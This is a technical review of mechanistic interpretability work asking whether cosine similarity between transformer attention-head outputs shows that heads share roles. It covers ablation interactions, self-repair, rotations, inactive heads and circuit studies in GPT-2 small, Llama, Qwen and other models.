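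In each of the first four rows, removing both heads does the same damage, to within rounding, as removing only the less important head. Taken literally, the damage from removing L0H1 is 1.51, and removing L0H2 as well repairs half of it. This could happen once, but a match in all four rows looks more like a programming error in which the second ablation in a layer overwrote the first, so that only one head was ever removed. We can't tell from the published numbers. But these four pairs are the only ones with both heads in the same layer and the only ones with high cosines, so such an error would produce all of the agreement between cosines and interactions.

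Even if the numbers are right, their sign supports the opposite conclusion. Three simple arrangements of two heads illustrate this, where we count total failure as a damage of 1.

| Arrangement | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

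Heads that can stand in for each other have a positive interaction, because the damage appears only when both are removed. A negative interaction is typical of heads that need each other, such as two steps in a chain. Here, removing either head alone does a lot of damage, which counts against the study's claim that when one head is missing, the other partly compensates. Compensation would make that damage small.

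*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also interprets the sign this way. It ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models, then only the rest of their group, then the whole group. In four models, the damage from ablating the two parts separately added up to well over the damage from ablating the whole group, which the paper describes as overlap between the parts. The same result would appear if both parts were necessary, or if ablating one part alone did nearly all the possible damage.

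It also matters whether researchers measure damage by degree. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied heads that push vision–language models towards an answer from prior knowledge when the picture contradicts it. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed the answer in many examples, and in 85.5% of those examples, ablating any one of them alone did not. But individual ablations did reduce the margin for the old answer, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. If researchers record only whether the answer changed, heads that each supply part of a sum will look like substitutes.

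The jet study also tested the heads without removing pairs. It switched off everything outside the circuit, then added the six heads back one at a time and tracked the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. The two most similar pairs gave different results. Adding L0H2 when its near-parallel partner L0H1 was already present raised the AUC only from 0.905 to 0.909, as expected if one can stand in for the other. But adding L1H3 raised it from 0.909 to 0.947, the largest gain after the first head, even though L1H0, which has a cosine of 0.95 with L1H3, was already present.

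Using mean outputs may be part of the reason, since heads with parallel means can still respond differently to particular jets. If two heads share only a constant, a fixed vector could supply it without either head. A better test would be easy to run on this model, which already multiplies each head's output by a learned number. The researcher would set one head's multiplier to zero, raise the other's by the factor from the merging formula, and measure how much performance drops.

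### A model in which a head is a direction

Cosine similarity works best when a direction fully describes a head, as in the mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. Every token in a sequence is random noise, except that one token also contains a signal, and the task is to output that token. The signal is a combination of a few hidden directions, which the paper calls features. Each head consists of a single vector $k$, with no value or output matrices. It scores every token by its dot product with $k$, applies softmax and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The model then averages the heads' outputs.

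Two heads with the same $k$ give the same output on every input, so either can replace the other. If their vectors differ only in length, they respond to the same signal, but one attends more sharply. Here the cosine between the heads' vectors compares what the heads compute.

In the simplest version there are two heads and two features. One feature is present with the same sign in every sequence, and the other is positive in half of them and negative in the rest. Early in training both heads align with the constant feature. Later they split, and one takes the positive version of the second feature while the other takes the negative. If their vectors end up as $(a, b)$ and $(a, -b)$, their cosine is

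$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

This is 1 before the split, 0.6 if $a = 2b$ and 0 if $a = b$. The paper's numerical solutions follow the same pattern, with a cosine that rises with the strength of the constant feature and falls with the strength of the other. (The paper uses "specialization" as its name for the cosine itself, so its wording has specialisation growing as the heads become more alike.)

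With ordinary softmax, each head learns a combination of features, such as "plus the first, minus the second, plus the third", and three features allow eight of these. If the features have equal weight, two heads that differ in one sign have a cosine of 1/3, so clustering at 0.80 would find eight groups for three features. But the trained model needs only about one head per feature, so five of the eight heads could be removed even though no two are similar enough to cluster together.

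This depends on the form of softmax. The paper tests an alternative that normalises over all heads together, so that a head with low scores contributes almost nothing. With this version, heads tend to align with single features. When the signal was a handwritten digit, ten ordinary heads each learned a blend of digits, while ten using the alternative learned clearly distinct digit patterns.

### Heads that share attention but not output

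Engineers also save computation by grouping heads that attend to the same tokens. This grouping reflects only the QK map, so it doesn't by itself show how many different heads a model needs.

*CHAI* (Agarwal, Acun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for sharing attention scores between heads, built for Meta's LLaMA and OPT models. It clusters the heads in each layer by the correlation of their attention scores, then computes the scores for one head per cluster and uses them for the others. In one LLaMA-7B layer, 28 of the 32 heads formed one cluster and the other four formed two pairs, with correlations above 0.95 within each cluster. Sharing scores lowered accuracy by at most 3.2% across three models and five datasets.

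Cluster membership changed with the text, so the method determines it again for each request, after the first five tokens. Agarwal and colleagues also note that many heads in LLaMA-7B attend mainly to the first token. That alone would make their scores correlate, whatever the heads do when they attend to other tokens.

In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) average the queries and keys of many heads into one proxy head, which ranks blocks of a long text by importance. Each real head then attends only to the top-ranked blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single proxy could stand in for all 32 heads in a layer, and the model averaged 90.2 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 89.5 with full attention. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxies. The heads still overlapped when the researchers excluded the tokens at the start of the text, so the overlap isn't only due to many heads attending to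 the first token.

This does not show that a Llama layer has one role and a Qwen layer four, because the proxy only narrows down which blocks each head attends to. The number of blocks is set separately for each head, since some heads concentrate on a few tokens and others spread widely, and each head still computes its own attention within its blocks. Each head also keeps its own OV map, so two heads that attend to the same token can write perpendicular or even opposite vectors, roughly as the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small do.

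### Backups that appear after a removal

Some heads take over when another head is removed, even though the two did not look similar beforehand. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

The backup name movers of GPT-2 small are the standard example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the model's preference for the right name as a difference in logits, the scores before the final softmax. Removing all three name movers lowered this difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, a positive interaction that one would expect from real substitutes.

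To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time. Ranking by single ablations in the intact model did so 60% of the time, and the best of the other intact-model methods they tried did so 67% of the time. The growth was specific to removing the name movers. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

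They also prove that this is more than a weakness of particular methods. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect in the intact model as a head that never does anything useful. If two heads have identical activations, they also have identical cosines with every other head. Clustering the intact model's outputs therefore cannot tell such a backup from a useless head. (If the dormant head writes exactly zero, it has no cosine at all.)

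"Dormant" may be the wrong picture, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensating components were active all along, pushing against the component that the researcher later removed. Instead of removing a signal outright, they vary its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measure how much another component contributes to the right answer. In their account the contribution follows a straight line:

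$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

A component with own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is removed, and 2 when the signal is reversed. It looks idle at first and then seems to switch on, though only its input has changed. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 single directions, mostly neurons, in four language models that judged statements true or false. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and negative for 52 of those 68. In GPT-2 small's circuit for names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. The lines also predicted the contributions at held-out intermediate signal strengths, although Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might fit as well.

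Ahmad and colleagues give a simpler account of self-repair than the previous one. According to them, the most systematic earlier study was by Rushing and Nanda in 2024, and it concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to the normalisation step that rescales the stream, but in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, this step explained at most 4.5% of it.

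*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of more than one process in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one after another, the backup heads' contribution grew. Other heads, which normally suppress the token the model is about to copy, gradually stopped doing so, and their suppression was almost gone by the tenth removal. This decline fits the idea that the suppressing heads offset the retrieval heads' output and do less when there is less to offset. The backup heads' growth is harder to explain as a direct response to the retrieval heads, because cutting only the direct path between them did not increase the backups' contribution.

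Self-repair can also happen in stages. In an informal experiment, the forum post *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* gave Llama-3-8B pairs of numbers related by a rule (double the first and add three). Ablating every head in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the answer, but heads in layer 13 became strongly active. Ablating those too made heads in layer 15 strongly active. Clustering outputs from the intact model would have given an analyst no reason to group these heads together.

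Counterweights, components that oppose another component, are the most awkward case for cosine similarity. A counterweight may write in the opposite direction to the other component, with a cosine near −1, yet the change in its output preserves the answer when the other is removed.

### Synergy and redundancy in 45 pairs of heads

The interaction between two heads can also depend on which other heads are working. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from the circuit for names and ran GPT-2 small with every possible subset of them active, 1,024 in all, replacing the others with their averages. For heads $i$ and $j$ and a set $C$ of other active heads, let $L_0$ be the model's loss with only $C$ active, $L_i$ and $L_j$ the losses after adding one of the two heads, and $L_{ij}$ the loss after adding both. Their measure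 comes to

$$\Delta = (L_i - L_{ij}) - (L_0 - L_j)$$

A lower loss is better, so the first bracket is how much head $j$ helps when head $i$ is active, and the second is how much it helps when $i$ is not. The result is positive if adding both heads helps more than the sum of their separate gains, and negative if it helps less. This is the jet study's interaction with the sign reversed, so that study's values of −1.5 would count as strong synergy here.

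Each pair has 256 possible sets $C$. Aghilar and colleagues define the pair's synergy as the largest positive value over all of them, and its redundancy as the size of the largest negative value. A pair can therefore have both. They report averages for these groups, which cover 19 of the 45 pairs:

| Heads | Pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
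| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The paper's caption describes pairs within a class as dominated by redundancy, but the numbers show more synergy than redundancy for the name movers and about five times as much for the S-inhibition heads. The main text correctly calls the S-inhibition pairs mildly synergistic.

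The one clearly redundant pair in the table comes from two different classes, duplicate token and induction, which work differently but serve the same later heads. Redundancy here depends on how the model uses the heads rather than how they work. The numbers also show that heads with the same job need not be interchangeable. Aghilar and colleagues did not compute cosines, so we can't tell from these numbers whether this pair's outputs are parallel.

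The largest value over 256 sets may come from a set in which most of the circuit is missing, and it would then be weak evidence about the normal model. An engineer deciding which head to remove would learn more from averages over the sets, or from the values for the intact circuit alone.

### Causal and informational redundancy

"Redundant" is used for two different properties, which causes much of the confusion. Two heads are informationally redundant if one's output can be predicted from the other's. A head is causally redundant if the model behaves the same without it. Neither property implies the other. Two heads with equal, parallel outputs carry the same information, but the model may need their combined strength. A head that counteracts other heads may carry unique information, yet the model may still give the same answers without it.

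High cosine similarity between two heads' outputs is evidence of informational redundancy, but only of the kind where one output is a scaled copy of the other. If one head writes a rotated copy of another's output into a different part of the residual stream, the two outputs carry the same information, but their cosine similarity can be zero. Showing that heads are causally redundant requires intervening on the model.

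Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, also test separately for two kinds of redundancy in models that take images and text. They replace a head's output with random noise of the same mean and spread, and call the head causally redundant if the direction of the layer's output barely changes. They also replace the image and the text with noise, and call the head information redundant if its own output barely changes. Information redundant heads carry little information about the input, which is different from carrying the same information as another head. Qin and colleagues point out that a head can have a rich internal pattern and still hardly affect the output.

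Their cut-offs are unsuitable for estimating how much redundancy a model has. A head counts as causally redundant only if its score is more than three standard deviations below the average for its layer. In any set of numbers, at most a tenth can be that far below the average, so the rule can label at most 3 heads in a layer of 32 as redundant, even if the model could do without 30 of them.

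## Where output similarity and function come apart

An attention head is a function that takes a context, meaning all the tokens up to some position, and returns the vector it adds to the residual stream there. Recording its outputs on 1,000 texts samples this function, and cosine similarity compares those samples with another head's. Two heads can therefore have a cosine similarity of 1 on the recorded texts and still behave differently on others. They can also apply the same operation to every text and have a cosine similarity of 0, if they write the results in orthogonal directions.

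### Two heads that agree on periodic text

Suppose a text repeats the same four tokens: A B C D A B C D A, and so on. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. At the fifth token, which is the second A, it attends to the B at position 2, because that B followed the first A. A positional head that always attends three positions back, whatever the tokens are, also attends to position 2 from the fifth token.

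The same thing happens at every later token. If a text has period $p$ and the $p$ tokens are all different, the last earlier occurrence of token $i$ is at position $i - p$, and the token after it is at

$$(i - p) + 1 = i - (p - 1)$$

A head that always attends $p - 1$ positions back also attends to this position. If the two heads are in the same layer and have the same OV map, they write the same vector at every token from the second period on, and the cosine similarity of their outputs there is 1. Neither recording more texts with this period nor using a shuffled baseline would separate them, because the two heads respond alike on these texts.

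One extra token is enough to separate the induction head from the positional head. In A B C D A B C D E A, the induction head at the last A attends to the B at position 6, while the positional head attends to the C at position 7. If the vectors for different tokens are orthogonal, the cosine similarity between the two heads' outputs at the last A is 0.

If the heads' output vectors have equal length, their cosine over a mixed collection of texts is the share of tokens at which both heads attend to the same thing. It is 0.9 if nine tenths of the tokens come from texts with period 4, and 0.2 if periods of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 are equally common. At a threshold of 0.80, an analyst would count one role using the first collection and two using the second.

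Training can produce positional rules of this kind. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a small model that has to copy one token. Each training sequence has some filler tokens, a trigger token, the answer, the same number of filler tokens, and the trigger again. The model must then give the answer. With five filler tokens in each stretch, the answer is at position 7 and the second trigger at position 13. An induction head solves the task by finding the first trigger and copying the token after it. But a head can also take the second trigger's position, add one and halve it, which gives 7 without using the tokens' identities. Both rules get every training sequence right. If the second stretch has nine filler tokens, the second trigger moves to position 17, and the positional rule wrongly picks position 9.

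Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of the training sequences determines which rule the model learns. If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with $\ell$ filler tokens per stretch, they measure variety by

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell / \ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell / \ell}$$

$R$ is 1 if the length never changes, and 0.14 if the lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common. When $R$ is low enough, the model learns induction and handles stretches of different lengths. When $R$ is high, the model relies on position and fails on some of them. Varied lengths weaken the positional signal because each length points to a different position, while the link between the two triggers stays the same.

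The proof covers a one-layer model and a simplified training procedure, so it doesn't show how often large models learn such shortcuts. After one training step on sequences of a single length, the model's attention weights contain both rules added together, which suggests that a model need not learn only one of them.

### Long and short prefixes in GPT-2 small

Researchers have wondered why language models have many induction heads that seem to do the same job. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a difference between two of them, heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small. They trained sparse autoencoders on the raw outputs of all the heads in a layer. These networks learn many directions, called features, and represent each vector using only a few of them. The researchers looked at the ten features most strongly attributed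 to each of the two heads. Head 5.1's features responded to text in which at least two tokens in a row had occurred before, such as A B C … A B, where C is the likely next token. They therefore proposed that head 5.1 needs a long matching prefix, while head 5.5 mostly works with a short one.

Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without the autoencoders by measuring each head's average attention to the token that induction would predict. On random tokens with a repeated prefix, head 5.5 scored 0.7 even when only one token matched. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with longer prefixes. In real examples of long prefixes, they also replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens, so that only one still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

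A common way to elicit induction would hide this difference. If an analyst runs the model on 50 different random tokens followed by an exact copy, 49 of the 50 tokens in the copy have a matching prefix of two or more tokens, and both heads attend to the predicted token at nearly all of them. The scores above measure only attention, and whether the heads' outputs are also similar depends on their OV maps. If those maps were alike, the two heads' outputs would have a high cosine similarity on this input, and only text with short matching prefixes would lower it.

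The difference may also explain why the circuit for sentences about Mary and John includes head 5.5 but not head 5.1. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma. Only one token matches, so a head that requires two matching tokens would not respond.

The same circuit contains another case of different functions that give the same output on the chosen text. The induction heads pass on a signal about where the first "John" is, but the original study did not settle what the signal encodes. It could be the name's position in the sentence, its distance from the second "John", or whether it comes before or after the word "and". The standard prompts hardly distinguish these possibilities.

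Kissane and colleagues tested what the induction heads' signal depends on by patching the outputs of the two attention layers that contain those heads. In one test, the replacement outputs came from prompts with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against a run with those outputs set to zero. In the other test, the prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", and the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends mainly on the word "and", which more prompts of the original kind could not have shown.

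### Heads that write almost nothing

Cosine similarity can also be high between heads that are doing nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Many heads then attend to the first token of the text. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is too.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured how common inactive heads are in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They tried 12 scores for identifying these heads, set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, and checked the models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The best score for most models was the average length of a head's raw output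 relative to those of the other heads in its layer. Scores based only on attention to the first token missed more than 7% of heads, because a head can also produce a tiny output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors.

The length of a raw output depends partly on the head's arbitrary coordinates, but the effect of setting that output to zero does not. The exam is a bigger limitation, because a head that matters only for writing poetry, for example, would count as inactive.

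Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, however short they are. Suppose two heads are active on one token in ten, where they write perpendicular vectors of length 10. On the other nine, both write the same vector of length 0.1. The mean of their cosines at each token is 0.9, so at a threshold of 0.80 they count as one role, solely because of the tokens where both are inactive. Their flattened cosine, which joins each head's outputs across all tokens into one vector before comparing them, is 0.001. Flattening would not help if both heads were inactive throughout the sample, because it still divides by their total length, however small.

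In a model with 144 heads, 12% is about 17 heads. Clustering might merge them all into one group or count each as a separate role, depending on the directions of outputs that the model hardly uses. It would be better to set aside heads with very short outputs before clustering and report them separately.

The inactive heads may still have roles on other text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues select these heads separately for each input. They also cite an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the harm from removing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, a site for computer code.

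### The same operation in other directions

Suppose two heads attend to the same tokens and extract the same information, but whenever the first writes a vector $u$, the second writes $Ru$, where $R$ is a fixed rotation of the $d$-dimensional space both write into. Anyone who knows $R$ can recover either output from the other.

Scale the outputs to length 1, and suppose that over many inputs $u$ has no preferred direction. The matrix $uu^T$ then averages $I/d$, because its diagonal entries are the squares of the coordinates, which add up to 1, and its other entries average zero. The expected cosine is

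$$E[u^T R u] = \mathrm{trace}\left(R \; E[uu^T]\right) = \frac{\mathrm{trace}(R)}{d}$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R$. The table shows the result for several rotations, with the space divided into planes of two coordinates each.

| Rotation | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 60 degrees in every plane | 0.5 |
| 90 degrees in every plane | 0 |
| 90 degrees in half the planes, none in the rest | 0.5 |
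| 180 degrees in every plane | −1 |
| Chosen at random, in 64 dimensions | Typically within about 0.02 of 0 |

The cosine can therefore take any value from −1 to 1 even though the two heads carry exactly the same information. Real outputs have preferred directions, so the cosine depends mostly on how $R$ changes those directions. If 90% of the squared length lies along one direction that $R$ leaves unchanged, and $R$ rotates everything else by 90 degrees, the flattened cosine is 0.9.

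Switching from raw to written outputs removes the problem of arbitrary coordinates, but it doesn't help here because the written outputs themselves differ. If the analyst first rotated one head's outputs to match the other's as closely as possible, as Jin and colleagues did with value vectors, the cosine would rise to 1.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved a related result about whole networks. They studied linear networks with two layers of weights, which compute $W_2 W_1 x$. These networks can solve a task equally well with almost any internal representation, $W_1 x$. In one example, a network correctly placed items in a hierarchy while its internal vectors for the items traced the outline of an elephant. Networks with the same internal vectors can also compute different outputs from them.

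Braun and colleagues compared representations using the dot products between a network's vectors for different inputs. Rotating the vectors doesn't change these dot products, so the mismatch they found is more than a difference in coordinates. They also found that a network's representation must reflect the task if the network has to keep working when its weights change slightly at random. Tolerance of noisy inputs and good performance on new data don't require this. The proofs don't cover attention heads, but a similar pressure in training could leave real heads less free to vary than in the rotation example.

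*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses "function" differently from Braun and colleagues, which is why its claim that similar representations are always functionally similar seems to contradict theirs. It calls two representations functionally similar if the same things can be worked out from them, and representationally similar in the special case where the thing to work out is the whole input. Braun and colleagues look at what the rest of the network actually computes. Two heads with identical outputs could serve the same purposes, but the model may use them for different ones, for instance because one is in an earlier layer and more heads can read its output.

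### What later components read

A good objection to the rotation example is that the two heads may differ in function for a later head, which reads the stream only through its own query, key and value matrices. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices keeps 64 dimensions of the stream and discards the other 704. If one head writes a name into directions that the later head reads, and another writes the same name into directions that it does not read, only the first affects the later head.

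The reply relies on defining a role as an effect on particular components. If a role is only the operation, such as "find the repeated name and pass it on", the two heads share a role wherever they write. In this report, a role includes both the operation and its use, so whether the heads share one depends on the rest of the model. Suppose a later component applies a matrix $M$ to the first head's output $h$, and a different component applies $MR^T$ to the rotated output $Rh$. Since $MR^T R h = Mh$, both components receive the same input. If they do the same thing with it, the two heads have the same operation and the same use, even though the cosine similarity of their outputs can still be 0.

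*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) similarly argues that two independent computations can involve every neuron in a network and still occupy separate subspaces. It treats independence as something to test by checking whether a researcher can disrupt each computation without disrupting the other. The same test would work for heads. If removing one head's output harms only one behaviour, and removing another's harms only a different behaviour, the heads have different uses, whatever the cosine similarity of their outputs.

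Even if we accept the reply in full, we should not rely on ordinary cosine similarity, because it weights all directions equally, while later components weight some directions more than others. In this made-up case, three heads write vectors of length 1, and a later component reads only the last coordinate.

| Head | Output | What the component reads | Cosine with head P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.995, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 1 |
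| Q | (0.995, 0, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.98 |
| S | (0, 0.995, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

P and Q are near copies by cosine similarity, and S is unrelated to both, but P and S have identical effects on the later component while Q has the opposite effect. An analyst who knows which matrix $M$ the component applies can get the right answer by comparing $Mh_1$ with $Mh_2$ instead of $h_1$ with $h_2$. But hundreds of later components could read the output of a head in an early layer, and each has several matrices.

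### Heads that write against the name

The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small are a useful test of these definitions because they attend to the same name but push its score in opposite directions. If a negative name mover's OV map were exactly minus that of a name mover, its output would be the name mover's output rotated by 180 degrees in every plane, and the cosine between the two outputs would be −1.

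These heads have two roles if a role includes how a head's output is used. An analyst who compares attention patterns would count only one, as would an analyst who treats heads as equivalent whenever a rotation relates their outputs. The rotation criterion is therefore too loose on its own. A rotation leaves the use unchanged only if the components that read the outputs compensate for it. Both groups of heads affect the prediction directly through the same final matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each token, and that matrix does not flip the sign for the negative heads. One could still describe both groups as parts of a single mechanism that adjusts the model's confidence in a name, but swapping a head from one group for a head from the other would push the answer the wrong way.

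Opposing heads may also exist in other models. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit in Google's Gemma-2-2B that, on its own, named the right object more often than the full model did. They take this as a sign that some heads outside the circuit suppress the right answer, much as negative name movers do.

### Different heads for the same job

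Tang and colleagues studied how models keep track of objects in boxes. A typical prompt describes seven boxes ("the peach is in Box 1"), then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". Both "peach" and "watch" are correct. The researchers used path patching to trace the heads that produce each answer in CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model trained on code. They found one circuit for objects from the opening description and another for objects added by a "put" instruction. Each circuit has four groups of heads.

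| Group | Where it is active | Job | Heads, description circuit | Heads, "put" circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | At the earlier mention of the box number | Attend to the phrase and pass on the object's position | 10 | 21 |
| C | At the box number in the question | Attend to the earlier mention and pass the position on | 25 | 40 |
| B | At the last word | Attend to the box number in the question and send the position to group A | 26 | 20 |
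| A | At the last word | Attend to the object and raise its score | 45 | 37 |

The two circuits share a fair number of heads in groups A and B but very few in groups C and D. To test whether the different heads do the same job, Tang and colleagues swapped one group at a time. For example, they replaced group D of the description circuit with group D of the "put" circuit, mean-ablated every head outside this combination, and checked whether the right object was still among the top predictions. Swapping group D gave the highest accuracy of the four groups. They conclude that its heads serve a similar function in both circuits, binding an object to its box.

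High accuracy after swapping group D is convincing only if accuracy is low when the group is removed and not replaced. Otherwise, the circuit may simply work without the group. The Gemma-2-2B results are more informative here because they include a swap that failed. There too, the circuits had little overlap in groups C and D. Swapping group D worked well, but swapping group C did not, and its heads seemed to favour one kind of object or the other. Since overlap was low in both groups, only the swaps could show which one was interchangeable.

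Tang and colleagues compared which heads each circuit uses, not the heads' output vectors, so the study does not directly show that heads with low cosines share a role. But it does show another way cosines can miss a shared role. The group D heads of the two circuits work at different tokens, one set at the "1" in the opening description and the other at the "1" in the "put" instruction. A token-by-token cosine compares a head that is doing its job with one that is not. An analyst could instead compare each head's output at the token where it works, but would first have to know what its job is.

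They did compare directions at the last word of the prompt. They searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the position of a described object, then patched only those directions from another prompt. This redirected the model's answers equally well for described and "put" objects, as did patching directions chosen for "put" objects. So the two circuits write in the same subspace at this point in the model. This fits the reply about later components, since components that use both signals need them in directions they can read. The result is also less surprising because the groups active at the last word share many of their heads. It is unknown whether the largely separate heads of group D also write in shared directions.

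### Near-zero cosines in Qwen3-1.7B

*HydraHead* concludes from near-zero cosines in Qwen3-1.7B that the heads in a layer do different things. The rotation example calls this conclusion into question, because a near-zero cosine shows only that two outputs are not scaled copies of each other.

It is also not entirely clear which outputs were used to compute the cosines. *HydraHead* defines a head's output as the raw output. If the cosines come from those vectors, many could be near zero only because the heads use unrelated coordinates.

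The paper's better evidence is that the heads of a layer promote many different tokens under a logit lens, which multiplies a head's output by the model's final matrix as if no other component came after the head. The heads' full distributions over the vocabulary also differed strongly. Unlike cosine similarity, the logit lens compares outputs through a matrix that the model itself uses to read them. Two heads that write the same name in different directions would look different by cosine, but the logit lens would show that name for both if the final matrix could read it in both directions.

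Heads that promote different tokens can still have the same role. Suppose two heads copy whatever they attend to, and at some position one attends to "Mary" and the other to "store". The logit lens shows two different tokens, but both heads are copying. Conversely, an induction head and a name mover may both promote "Mary" after finding it in different ways. The logit lens also doesn't show the effect a head has through later heads. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small mainly affect where the name movers attend.

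*HydraHead* uses patching, rather than either measure, to find which heads matter. Its aim is to reduce the computation a model needs for long texts by keeping ordinary attention in some heads and giving the others a faster substitute. The task was to retrieve a number or code hidden in a long text, and patching replaced a head's output with its output from a prompt that had a different number or code in the same place. Only 29 of the 448 heads changed the result by at least 1% of the full effect, and 407 changed it by less than 0.5%. Ten layers contained both heads that mattered and heads that did not. Knocking out the highest-ranked heads, about 1% of the total, made retrieval fail almost completely, while knocking out the same number of random heads had little effect.

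The ranking also helped in practice. When the researchers kept ordinary attention in the top-ranked quarter of heads, the adapted model scored 98.7% on simple retrieval at text lengths the original model could handle, compared with 59.4% when they chose a quarter at random from the whole network. When they kept only the top-ranked tenth, the score fell to 89.1%, even though a tenth is more than the 29 heads that had seemed to matter. *HydraHead* suggests that the measurements may be incomplete or that the training could not preserve the model's abilities under such heavy compression. It also notes that patching one head at a time underestimates the importance of heads that have backups.

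These experiments show that heads in the same layer differ greatly in how much they matter for retrieval, but not how many different jobs the heads do. The 29 important heads might all copy the hidden number, or they might form a chain of several steps. The other 407 might all share one role, or each have a different one, on tasks that the study did not test. To find out whether two of the important heads share a role, a researcher could remove one and test whether scaling up the other's output, and rotating it if necessary, restores the answer. The test would need to cover both these prompts and prompts of a different kind.

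## Heads with several roles, and roles spread over several heads

Asking whether two heads share a role assumes that each head has only one role. Clustering makes the same assumption, because it puts each head in exactly one group. The number of groups can match the number of roles only if each head has one role and no role needs several heads.

### Three heads and two jobs

Suppose the flattened outputs of three heads are $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal and equally long. There are two jobs here. The first head does one, the second does the other, and the third does both. The cosines are

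$$\cos(a, b) = 0, \qquad \cos(a, a + b) = \cos(b, a + b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707$$

The number of groups depends on the threshold and the linkage:

| Threshold | Single | Average | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.707 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Between 0.354 and 0.707 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Between 0 and 0.354 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Single linkage never finds two groups, because the third head joins both of the others at the same similarity. Complete linkage can find two, but the third head is equally similar to the other two, so a tie-break, such as the order in which the analyst listed the heads, decides where it goes. In real data the two cosines would differ slightly, and a new sample of texts could move the head to the other group. In either group, the clustering shows only one of the head's two roles.

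The third head might write both of the other heads' vectors at every token, or it might write the first head's vector at some tokens and the second head's at others. The flattened cosines are the same in both cases. Effective rank doesn't reveal that the third head combines two roles either, because it is 1.89 for these three heads, the same as for two identical heads and one unrelated head.

Cosine similarities between heads shrink as each head does more jobs. If a share $p$ of a head's squared output goes to one job, its cosine with a specialist in that job is $\sqrt{p}$. At a threshold of 0.80, the head matches the specialist only if $p$ is at least 0.64, and the analyst then overlooks what the rest of the head's squared output, up to 36%, does. Two heads that each divide their output equally among five jobs and share one job have a cosine of only 0.20.

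### Ten features for each of 144 heads

How common such heads are in a real model is the subject of a survey by Kissane and colleagues, who looked at every head in GPT-2 small. They used the same sparse autoencoders that had revealed the difference between long-prefix and short-prefix induction heads. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ that covers all the heads in a layer and can be cut into twelve slices of 64 numbers, one per head. The share of the feature that belongs to head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

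$$s_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

(Rotating a head's internal coordinates doesn't change these shares, because it doesn't change the length of a slice.)

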